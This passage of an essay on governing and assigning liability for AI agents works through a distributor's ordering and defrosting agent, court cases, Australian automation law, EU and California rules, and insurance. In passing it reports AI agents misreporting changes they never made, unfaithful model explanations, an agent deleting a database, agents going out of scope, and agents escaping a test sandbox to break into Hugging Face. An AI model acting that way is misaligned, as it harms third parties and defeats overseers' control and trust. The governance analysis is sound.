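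**Separate credentials.** The agent that orders fish should have no right to record deliveries, release payments or post to the ledger. A warehouse worker records the count, and the small payment program described earlier releases the money. Giving one agent a different password for each of the four tasks wouldn't separate the duties, because it could still use all four. Agents also shouldn't share an account. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that shared accounts weaken the audit trail, since no one can tell from the log which agent acted.

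**A named owner.** *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, 2026) recommends that each AI tool have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the results. COSO, the American body behind a widely used internal control framework, commissioned the guidance. KPMG also recommends a central inventory of agents and their owners, because staff all over a company can now create agents. If an agent's owner leaves the distributor, somebody should take over the agent that day or pause it.

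**Independent reconciliation.** Someone other than the owner should regularly compare the agent's records with evidence the agent didn't produce. In the case of the missing cod, the bank statement would show a $4,000 payment and the supplier's statement would show 40 cases, so both would match the ledger. Only a count of the shelves would reveal that ten cases were missing.

Separate credentials can prevent a loss that reconciliation would find only after the money has gone. The 2025 revision of the US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* emphasizes preventive controls. A small distributor may have to rely more on reconciliation because it has few people to divide the duties among.

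For such a business, if one trusted bookkeeper used to place orders, make payments and keep the books, an agent with a fixed payee list and a weekly count by someone else is probably an improvement. Ordinary accounting software has also combined some of these steps for decades, but it follows fixed rules, which an auditor can test once and expect to hold until somebody changes them.

### Whether a second agent is an independent check

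The distributor might give the payment check to a second agent. If both agents run on the same model, KPMG's warning that a single flaw in a shared model can affect every agent at once applies to them. KPMG also notes that an agent may accept another's wrong output because checking that output isn't part of its task. Emett suggests cross-checking outputs across independent models.

A second agent running on a different model will still find 40 cases if it reads only the delivery note the first agent used. A copy of the first model that gets the warehouse worker's count will find 30 and can flag the discrepancy. For this error, the source of the information matters more than the model. The model matters more when the error is a misreading, such as taking crates for cases, because two copies reading the same form may well make the same mistake.

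For separation of duties, the distributor should treat two agents running on the same model as one person checking their own work. The second agent can still catch some slips, but it shouldn't replace the warehouse worker or the payment program, which can compare 30 with 40 without a language model. As with any checker, the distributor should test the second agent on the first agent's mistakes.

### What a useful record holds

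PwC proposes a good test of an agent's records: pick one of its transactions at random and try to reconstruct it from start to finish. For the short delivery, the distributor would need these entries:

| What to keep | Entry for the cod payment |
|---|---|
| The instruction | "Keep ten days' stock", with its date and author |
| The authority in force | The version of the mandate that applied that day: listed suppliers, at most $8,000 |
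| The information the agent saw | The order form, the shipping email and the invoice, as the agent received them |
| Each action and its effect | Payment of $4,000, with the bank's reference; stock record changed from 12 cases to 52 |
| Any approval | None needed below $8,000; otherwise who approved, when, and what they saw |
| The software | The model version, the standing instructions and the list of tools |

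With these entries, an auditor can see in a few minutes that the figure of 52 cases came from an email, not a count. Without the third row, the auditor would see only an ordinary delivery.

The harness and the outside systems should write the record and store it where the agent has no credentials. They also have to save the full text as the agent works, because products like Codex replace a long record with a shorter one during a task. Emett treats prompts and thresholds as settings that need the same control as any others, so the record should also show who changed them.

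*Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) argues that people should specify and record an agent's objectives, so that responsibility can be traced to those people, and that people should lead the auditing. The cold store's agent takes 200 actions a week and produces about 10,400 entries a year, which nobody will read in full. Software can flag unusual entries, and a person can read those and a random sample of the rest.

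The history should also carry over when the agent changes. Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* that an agent can lose its record of past failures when somebody redeploys it under a new identity. If the distributor renames its agent after an upgrade, it should keep the old errors on file under the new name.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

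After the short delivery, someone in accounts might ask the agent why it recorded 40 cases. The agent could answer that it relied on the shipping email. That may be true, but like the PocketOS agent's "confession", the answer is reconstructed afterwards. The model can't look up the computation that produced the entry, because the harness doesn't keep a record of it.

Turpin and colleagues tested such explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern. Those models are now old, but the air-handling agents that reported changes they had never made give little reason to trust newer agents' accounts without checking.

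Notes that an agent writes before it acts are somewhat better evidence of why it acted, because they become part of the prompt and can influence the next step, but they can also leave out what mattered. Rerunning the step in a sealed copy of the system with one thing changed is more reliable. If an agent that recorded 40 cases records 30 when only the email is changed to 30, and still records 40 when only the invoice is changed, the email probably determined the entry. The rerun needs the saved inputs and the same model version, and it needs several repetitions because a model's output can vary.

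### When the law gives the decision to an official

A company can let almost any person or system choose a supplier, but a public body often has less freedom because a statute gives that power to a particular official.

Ministers can't personally make every decision the law assigns to them. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), an official had requisitioned a food factory under wartime powers that belonged to the Commissioners. The English Court of Appeal held that officials may act in a minister's name without a formal delegation, because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. This reasoning fits software badly because an official, unlike software, has a post, can explain a decision under questioning and can lose the job over it.

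Officials also have more discretion than the written law suggests. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers effectively make policy through their everyday decisions, because they have too many cases, too little time and rules that don't settle everything. In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers changed this in Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Caseworkers first became screen-level staff who entered data into a program. Later the program handled most cases by itself, and the people who designed it and translated the law into code made the important choices.

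Like a caseworker, an AI agent can weigh the details of each case, so its designers no longer settle the outcome in advance. But no official weighs those details, and courts and auditors have no fixed rule to read.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to consider whether a computer-generated letter reflects a decision if no official has thought about its contents. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer typed some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, a figure "inclusive of" estimated interest. The officer didn't read the letter before it went out. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time, but the tax office later said it had never decided to cancel the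 interest.

Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They read the letter as Pintarich had, but held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, and thought the situation unlikely to arise often.

The third judge, Duncan Kerr, doubted that. He wrote that automated systems were already making decisions without human mental processes, and that an agency shouldn't be able to disown a letter that looks like a decision to everyone who receives it. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

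Unlike Air Canada, which had to stand by its chatbot's mistake, the Australian tax office was not bound by a mistaken letter produced from a template. The cases were decided under different law, and the judges in the tax case, *Pintarich*, refused to consider arguments from contract and estoppel (a rule that can hold someone to a promise others have relied on) because Pintarich had raised them too late. Still, if an agent wrote and sent such a letter with no officer involved, the majority's test would be even harder to meet. *Deliberation and automation*, a law article about the case, calls for a more flexible and modern reading of "decision".

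### Recent Australian rules and audits

Parliament can avoid the problem by naming a responsible person in the statute. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts Australia's federal laws, says a computer system needs express legislative authority to make a decision under legislation, and the law must nominate a person, by position or title, with ultimate responsibility. The law typically treats the computer's decision as that person's own.

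Treating a person as the legal author of automated decisions settles who is responsible for them, but it doesn't make that person look at each case. A chief executive who is the legal author of a million such decisions has formal authority over all of them but real authority over hardly any.

Australia's new law on its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities, goes further than earlier ones. It received Royal Assent on 20 August 2026, according to PWDA's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026). The bill let the head of the scheme's agency automate paying or rejecting claims and approving some support plans, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). It covered computer programs in general, not AI agents specifically.

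As first drafted, the National Disability Insurance Scheme amendment bill expressly let programs exercise discretion and make evaluative judgments. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) said that, to their knowledge, this was unprecedented in Australian law. They accept automation when a benefit depends only on whether somebody's name is in a database, since they see little difference between a person and a program checking it. They would also allow automated discretion where it clearly benefits the person affected.

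The government then agreed to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Plan Partners' *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law* adds that participants will be able to have a person review automated decisions. In a statement carried by abilityNEWS, the welfare group ACOSS welcomed some of the late protections but warned of a repeat of Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients.

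Earlier automated systems give some reason for the worry. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 Commonwealth Ombudsman report, subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't", which found that a government department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' income support. Caseworkers can start applying a new law the day they learn of it, but a program keeps applying the old one until somebody rewrites it. An AI agent could read the new law, but its mandate and saved instructions might be just as out of date.

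In another of their examples, a tool sets funding for older people's care, and human assessors must accept its result. By March 2026 people had requested 834 reviews. Without the number of assessments, that figure can't show whether the tool makes more mistakes than assessors did. But requiring assessors to accept the result removes the main reason for having them, which is to notice when it doesn't suit the person being assessed.

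### Lost skills

Staff who stop doing a task may become worse at it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

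Airline pilots did better in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014), which tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off at various points. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even though many rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display.

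If purchasing is similar, after two years with the agent the clerk will still know how to fill in an order form but may no longer know which supplier sends short deliveries or how much cod sells before Easter. Ordering by hand one day a month would preserve some of this knowledge and take only about 3% of the agent's working days.

### Dependence on a supplier

The distributor doesn't control the model its agent runs on. Emett notes that a vendor's update can change how a tool performs, and customers see little of how the vendor trains and changes its models. The product built around the model can also affect the agent's behavior. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the same model went out of scope far more often in one coding product than in another.

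Companies often rely on SOC 1 reports, in which an auditor examines a supplier's controls relevant to its customers' financial reporting. KPMG warns that standard reports may not address the risks of agents, and that AI certifications generally don't cover the specific points where a customer's own process could go wrong.

The distributor can ask for notice of updates, keep using a fixed version of the model where the supplier offers one, and run its saved test cases on a rival model once or twice a year. If the caps, payee list and records are in its own systems, they will still work after it switches models. Companies also depend on their employees, and a purchasing clerk who resigns takes away years of unwritten knowledge, whereas an agent's instructions stay in a file.

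### Delegation by habit

An organization can also gradually give an agent more to do without deciding to. Users of Claude Code, for example, let it do more without approval as they gain experience. Similarly, by 2024, Australian statutes contained 46 provisions that let computers make decisions, and Brennan and colleagues complain that Parliament added them ad hoc, without consistent safeguards.

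Some of this growth is justified, because users who have watched an agent succeed several hundred times have some reason to trust it. The danger is that they may also give it a new task because it did well on a different one. If the cold store's agent orders fish well, a busy employee might start forwarding customers' complaints to it, and within a few months it could be granting refunds that no one authorized.

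Every three months, the agent's owner can use the action log to list the kinds of action the agent has taken and compare them with the kinds somebody has approved in writing. If a kind of action, such as issuing refunds, hasn't been approved, the owner either approves it with a limit or removes the agent's access to it.

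## Deciding who answers for harm

When an agent grants unauthorized refunds, the distributor loses its own money. Deciding who pays is harder when the agent injures someone who never dealt with the distributor.

Suppose the cold store is in Truckee, in California's mountains, and the distributor also lets its agent schedule defrosting. Once a day a heater melts the frost off the cooling coils, and the water drains through a pipe to the gutter outside. A timer used to start the heater at noon. The facility manager asks the agent to cut electricity costs, and it moves the defrosting to 3 a.m., when power is cheap. One January night the water freezes on the pavement. At 6 a.m. a woman walking to work slips on the ice and breaks her hip. Her treatment and lost wages come to $80,000.

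The fish stayed within the required temperature range, and the agent didn't break any instructions. The woman can't sue software, so she has to identify a person or company and show why they owe her compensation.

### Who chose, who could have prevented it, who profits

In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) divides responsibility among the developer, the deployer and the user, who makes the request. Brinsa adds that "developer" can cover several companies, such as the maker of the model and the maker of the product built on it. In Truckee, the distributor is the deployer, and the manager is the user.

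| | What they chose | How they could have prevented the fall | What they gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model weighs side effects | Better training, but without knowing about the pipe | Fees for each use |
| Product developer | That the agent changes schedules without asking | A warning when a change affects people outside | A subscription |
| Distributor | To let the agent control defrosting | Moving the pipe, or fixing the hours | Lower electricity bills |
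| Facility manager | To ask for lower costs | Asking what else the schedule affects | Little or nothing |

The distributor comes first because it knew the building and could have moved the pipe cheaply. If the manager had forbidden defrosting at night and the product had lost that instruction while shortening its record of the task, the product developer would come first instead, because it would have been best placed to prevent the harm.

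In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) calls this spread of responsibility the "many hands problem" and warns that agency law could make it worse. A company is generally liable for its employees' careless acts at work, but much less often for those of an independent contractor it doesn't control. If courts treated AI agents like contractors, a deployer could reduce its liability by supervising its agent less.

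Kolt would instead look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. These can be different companies. The distributor can move a pipe for a few hundred dollars, while the model developer has far more money. Making the richest company pay would compensate the woman but give the distributor little reason to check its pipes.

### Whether agents need new rules

Kolt's case for new rules starts from three old problems of delegation. The principal often can't tell what an agent can do before hiring it, or judge afterwards how well it did the job. The agent needs discretion, because an instruction such as "make $1 million on a retail web platform" leaves nearly every decision to the agent. And the agent may not be loyal. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, and thinks incompetence is more often the problem.

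The usual remedies work poorly on software. Bonuses and fines don't motivate it. A developer could train an agent to value its own money, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Close supervision is expensive when an agent works faster than people can follow, and shutting the agent down may be costly for a business that depends on it. Kolt therefore wants ways to identify agents, logs of what they do, better access for outside auditors, and liability for the people and companies behind them.

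Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reply that nobody needs to motivate or punish software, because engineers can redesign it. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid. Their main technical point is that when an agent sends a shop an absurd order through an API, the interface that connects the two programs, the shop's own system can reject it. American online retail, worth more than $1 trillion, already relies on such checks. They would also train agents in duties taken from agency law, such as avoiding conflicts of interest, and have them explain their actions so that users can prevent or reverse mistakes.

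They also warn against treating software as a person. If an agent became a legal person, its owner could use it to avoid liability, much as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

This reply is strongest for purchases, where the other side can refuse and often has a reason to. It is weaker when the other side's system accepts any request made with a valid token, as the hosting company's system did in the PocketOS case. It offers very little to the woman in Truckee, who had no system that could have rejected the water. Desai and Riedl criticize Kolt for neglecting third parties to contracts, but their own remedy mostly protects third parties who run computer systems.

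The two articles are closer in substance than their tone suggests. Kolt also uses agency law only as an analogy, and Desai and Riedl accept that agents will make mistakes. The articles differ over whether gradually improving existing infrastructure is enough.

Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. Software has no intentions, so a company might escape those rules by giving the work to an agent. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose objective standards, so that nobody owes others less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. A court would ask what a reasonable person would have done in the agent's place, or treat the agent as if it had intended the foreseeable results of its actions. The people and companies behind the agent would then answer for the harm.

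Desai and Riedl object that this language encourages readers to credit software with human abilities. But they acknowledge that Ayres and Balkin are really asking which people should be responsible.

### Agents as tools

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejects talk of rogue agents altogether, seeing it as a way for companies to avoid liability. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. He wants to enforce existing consumer protection law before considering new powers. Lina Khan, the FTC's previous chair, has also called for enforcing existing law against AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026).

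Ferguson's remarks have no legal force, but the FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR that reportedly covers agents operating outside their test environments.

Ferguson's position may also be narrower than it sounds. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. As Brinsa recounts, he argued that the provider of a product with lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. By that reasoning, calling an agent a tool doesn't make its developer responsible for every harm.

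According to Brinsa, Ferguson also said that when companies claimed a system had escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. That describes overreach poorly, because nobody told the agent at PocketOS to delete a database. But people had created the token it used, so a court could still hold them responsible for the access the token gave.

### When the deployer was careful and the agent wasn't

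None of these views would make the agent itself pay. They mainly disagree about cases where the people did everything reasonable and the agent still behaved badly.

Suppose the distributor had hired an engineer to inspect the drain, tested the agent for a month and told it to avoid any danger to passers-by. The agent had the weather forecast and the plan of the pipes, but still moved the defrosting to a freezing night. If a human employee had done this, the distributor would have to pay, however carefully it had chosen and trained that person. That rule doesn't directly cover software. If a court looks only at how carefully people built, connected and instructed the tool, the woman may get no compensation.

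Under Ayres and Balkin's principle, she would be compensated, because using an agent can't reduce the distributor's duty. This seems the better result, since the distributor chose the agent and keeps the savings, while the woman had no say in whether a person or a program scheduled the defrosting. The argument against it is that comparing software with a reasonable person can be awkward, because an agent may read a hundred weather reports better than an employee and still overlook a puddle that any employee would have seen.

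Agency law generally limits a principal's liability to foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents whose behaviour is hard to predict, because victims of the least predictable agents could have the weakest claims. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how precisely a court describes it. If an agent moves defrosting to 3 a.m. to save a few dollars and the water freezes on a pavement, anybody could have foreseen the ice, though few people would have foreseen the agent's decision that led to it.

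Laws that require intent leave a wider gap. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents because the main federal one, which Amazon invoked against Perplexity, requires intent. If an agent breaks into a system and nobody intended it to, a prosecutor may have no one to charge, although a claim based on carelessness wouldn't require intent.

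### What California and the European Union have settled

In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that no one could yet say who is liable for the break-ins by AI agents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than write new rules. Congress is drafting bills, but two existing laws already settle part of the question.

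California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies when someone is sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used. They can't argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to a company that only uses an agent as well as to the developer of the underlying model.

AB 316 stops defendants from using "the agent did it" as an excuse, but it doesn't create a new right to compensation. The plaintiff still has to prove a claim such as negligence. The defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that a reasonable company couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. AB 316 therefore doesn't settle whether the woman in the case of the careful distributor gets paid.

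The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further in holding developers liable. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

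A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability to keep learning after release. Several other rules also matter for agents:

- A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after release if they come from updates it controls, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.
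- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, once the claimant has shown that they are likely.
- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer.

The last rule could apply to some deployers. Entering a temperature range is probably ordinary use, but retraining a model or removing its safety checks might count as a substantial modification.

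The Directive compensates only individuals. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally, so the distributor couldn't use it to recover the price of the thawed fish. It also does little about a deployer that carelessly uses a product that isn't defective, which national law still governs. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make such claims against AI users and developers easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

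### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, and no person had told them to attack the company.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Responsibility is easier to assign here than in Truckee, because OpenAI built the models, ran the test and chose the safeguards. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta dismisses the idea of rogue AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI removed protections for testing, used a flawed test environment, and missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had got out.

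This makes the dispute about what OpenAI could have foreseen, which AB 316 leaves open to argument. Bonta adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. For foreseeability, the important number is how many of those incidents came before the attack.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

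The point about other labs could help OpenAI show that it did no worse than its competitors. But it also suggests the danger was well known. Since at least *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, American courts have held that a whole industry's practice can fall short of reasonable care.

The suit probably won't settle who compensates those harmed by an agent. Bonta relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, and is asking the court to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up profits. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

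### Blaming the nearest person

Blame can fall on someone who had very little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident with an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where investigators and the press focused on operators who were struggling with confusing systems.

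In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software didn't correctly identify her or predict her path. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor oversight and its failure to prevent the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

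The driver was partly to blame, since watching the road was the job. Elish's idea is useful because it also draws attention to other decisions, including Uber's choice to rely on one person staying alert through hours in which almost nothing happened.

At the cold store, the facility manager would be in this position. Suppose the agent had sent a request reading "Move defrost to 03:00, saves $5 a day", and the manager had approved it along with forty others. The record would show that the manager consented to the change. To judge how much blame the manager deserves, an investigator should find out whether the request mentioned the pipe, how long the manager had to read it and whether anyone with that workload would have noticed. California employers generally have to cover losses employees incur in doing their jobs, so the manager probably wouldn't pay the woman, but could still be fired.

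### Insurance

A business's general liability policy may not pay for harm involving an AI agent, even if it would normally cover an accident such as a passer-by slipping outside. Many American insurers use standard wording from Verisk, which made optional clauses available in January 2026. One version excludes injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. For policies that cover directors and professional mistakes, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI.

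A clause that excludes harm "arising out of" AI could apply to the fall in Truckee because a language model chose the hour, even though water and frost were the immediate cause. The distributor should look for such clauses before it connects the agent to anything, and ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers physical harm that results from the agent's decisions.

Insurers worry about many claims arriving at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a very large loss at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by one AI provider's mistake. Losses can occur together in this way when many companies rely on the same model.

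Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when a system performs worse than it did in initial tests, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy might not help the distributor, because its agent's performance had not declined when it moved the defrosting.

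The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure agents, links its cover to a standard with independent audits and repeated testing. A distributor applying for any of this cover should expect questions about what the agent can change, which limits are enforced outside the model, who can stop it and what the logs record. A careful deployer would want to know these things anyway, and a lower premium would give less careful deployers a reason to find out. The answers have to be true, since an insurer may refuse to pay if the distributor said it had a spending cap that nobody had switched on.

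Insurance can also spare victims from having to work out whom to sue. Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer generally compensates people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Lawmakers could do the same for agents that control equipment, though they would first have to require insurance and make sure companies could buy it.

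### What the woman in Truckee could recover

The woman would probably sue the distributor for negligence. Under AB 316, the distributor could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose the hour on its own. It could argue that the accident was unforeseeable, but that is hard to believe when the drain empties beside a pavement in a mountain town.

American judges sometimes test for negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. If moving the pipe costs $500 and there is a 1% chance each winter of an $80,000 injury, the expected loss is $800 in the first winter alone, so the distributor should have moved the pipe. If water sometimes froze there in the daytime, the distributor should have moved it even with the old timer, and the night schedule made this more urgent.

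Suppose a jury adds $120,000 for pain to the $80,000 economic loss. It finds the distributor 80% at fault, the company that installed the pipe 10%, and the product developer 10%, because the agent changed the schedule without any check on side effects. In California, each negligent defendant may have to pay all of the economic loss, but only its own share of the compensation for pain.

| | Economic loss | Share for pain | Most it could have to pay |
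|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor | $80,000 | $96,000 | $176,000 |
| Installer | $80,000 | $12,000 | $92,000 |
| Product developer | $80,000 | $12,000 | $92,000 |

The woman can't collect more than $200,000 in total, and a defendant that pays more than its share of the economic loss can seek the difference from the others. But if the distributor and the installer were both bankrupt, the developer would owe $92,000 despite being only 10% at fault. Developers' contracts often require deployers to cover such costs. Such a clause can bind the distributor, but it can't reduce what the woman is owed, and it is worth little if the distributor has no money.

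If the fall had happened in Innsbruck, she could also claim against the product developer under the new European rules, without proving that it was careless. She would have to show that people are entitled to expect an agent sold for controlling buildings to consider frost before it releases water outdoors. The developer would blame the pipe, but if the court still found the product defective, the distributor's part in the accident wouldn't reduce what the developer owed her. The developer could try to recover some of that money from the distributor.

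If the Truckee distributor's insurer relied on an AI exclusion, the distributor might have to pay the $176,000 itself. At $5 a day, the new defrosting schedule would take about 96 years to save that much.
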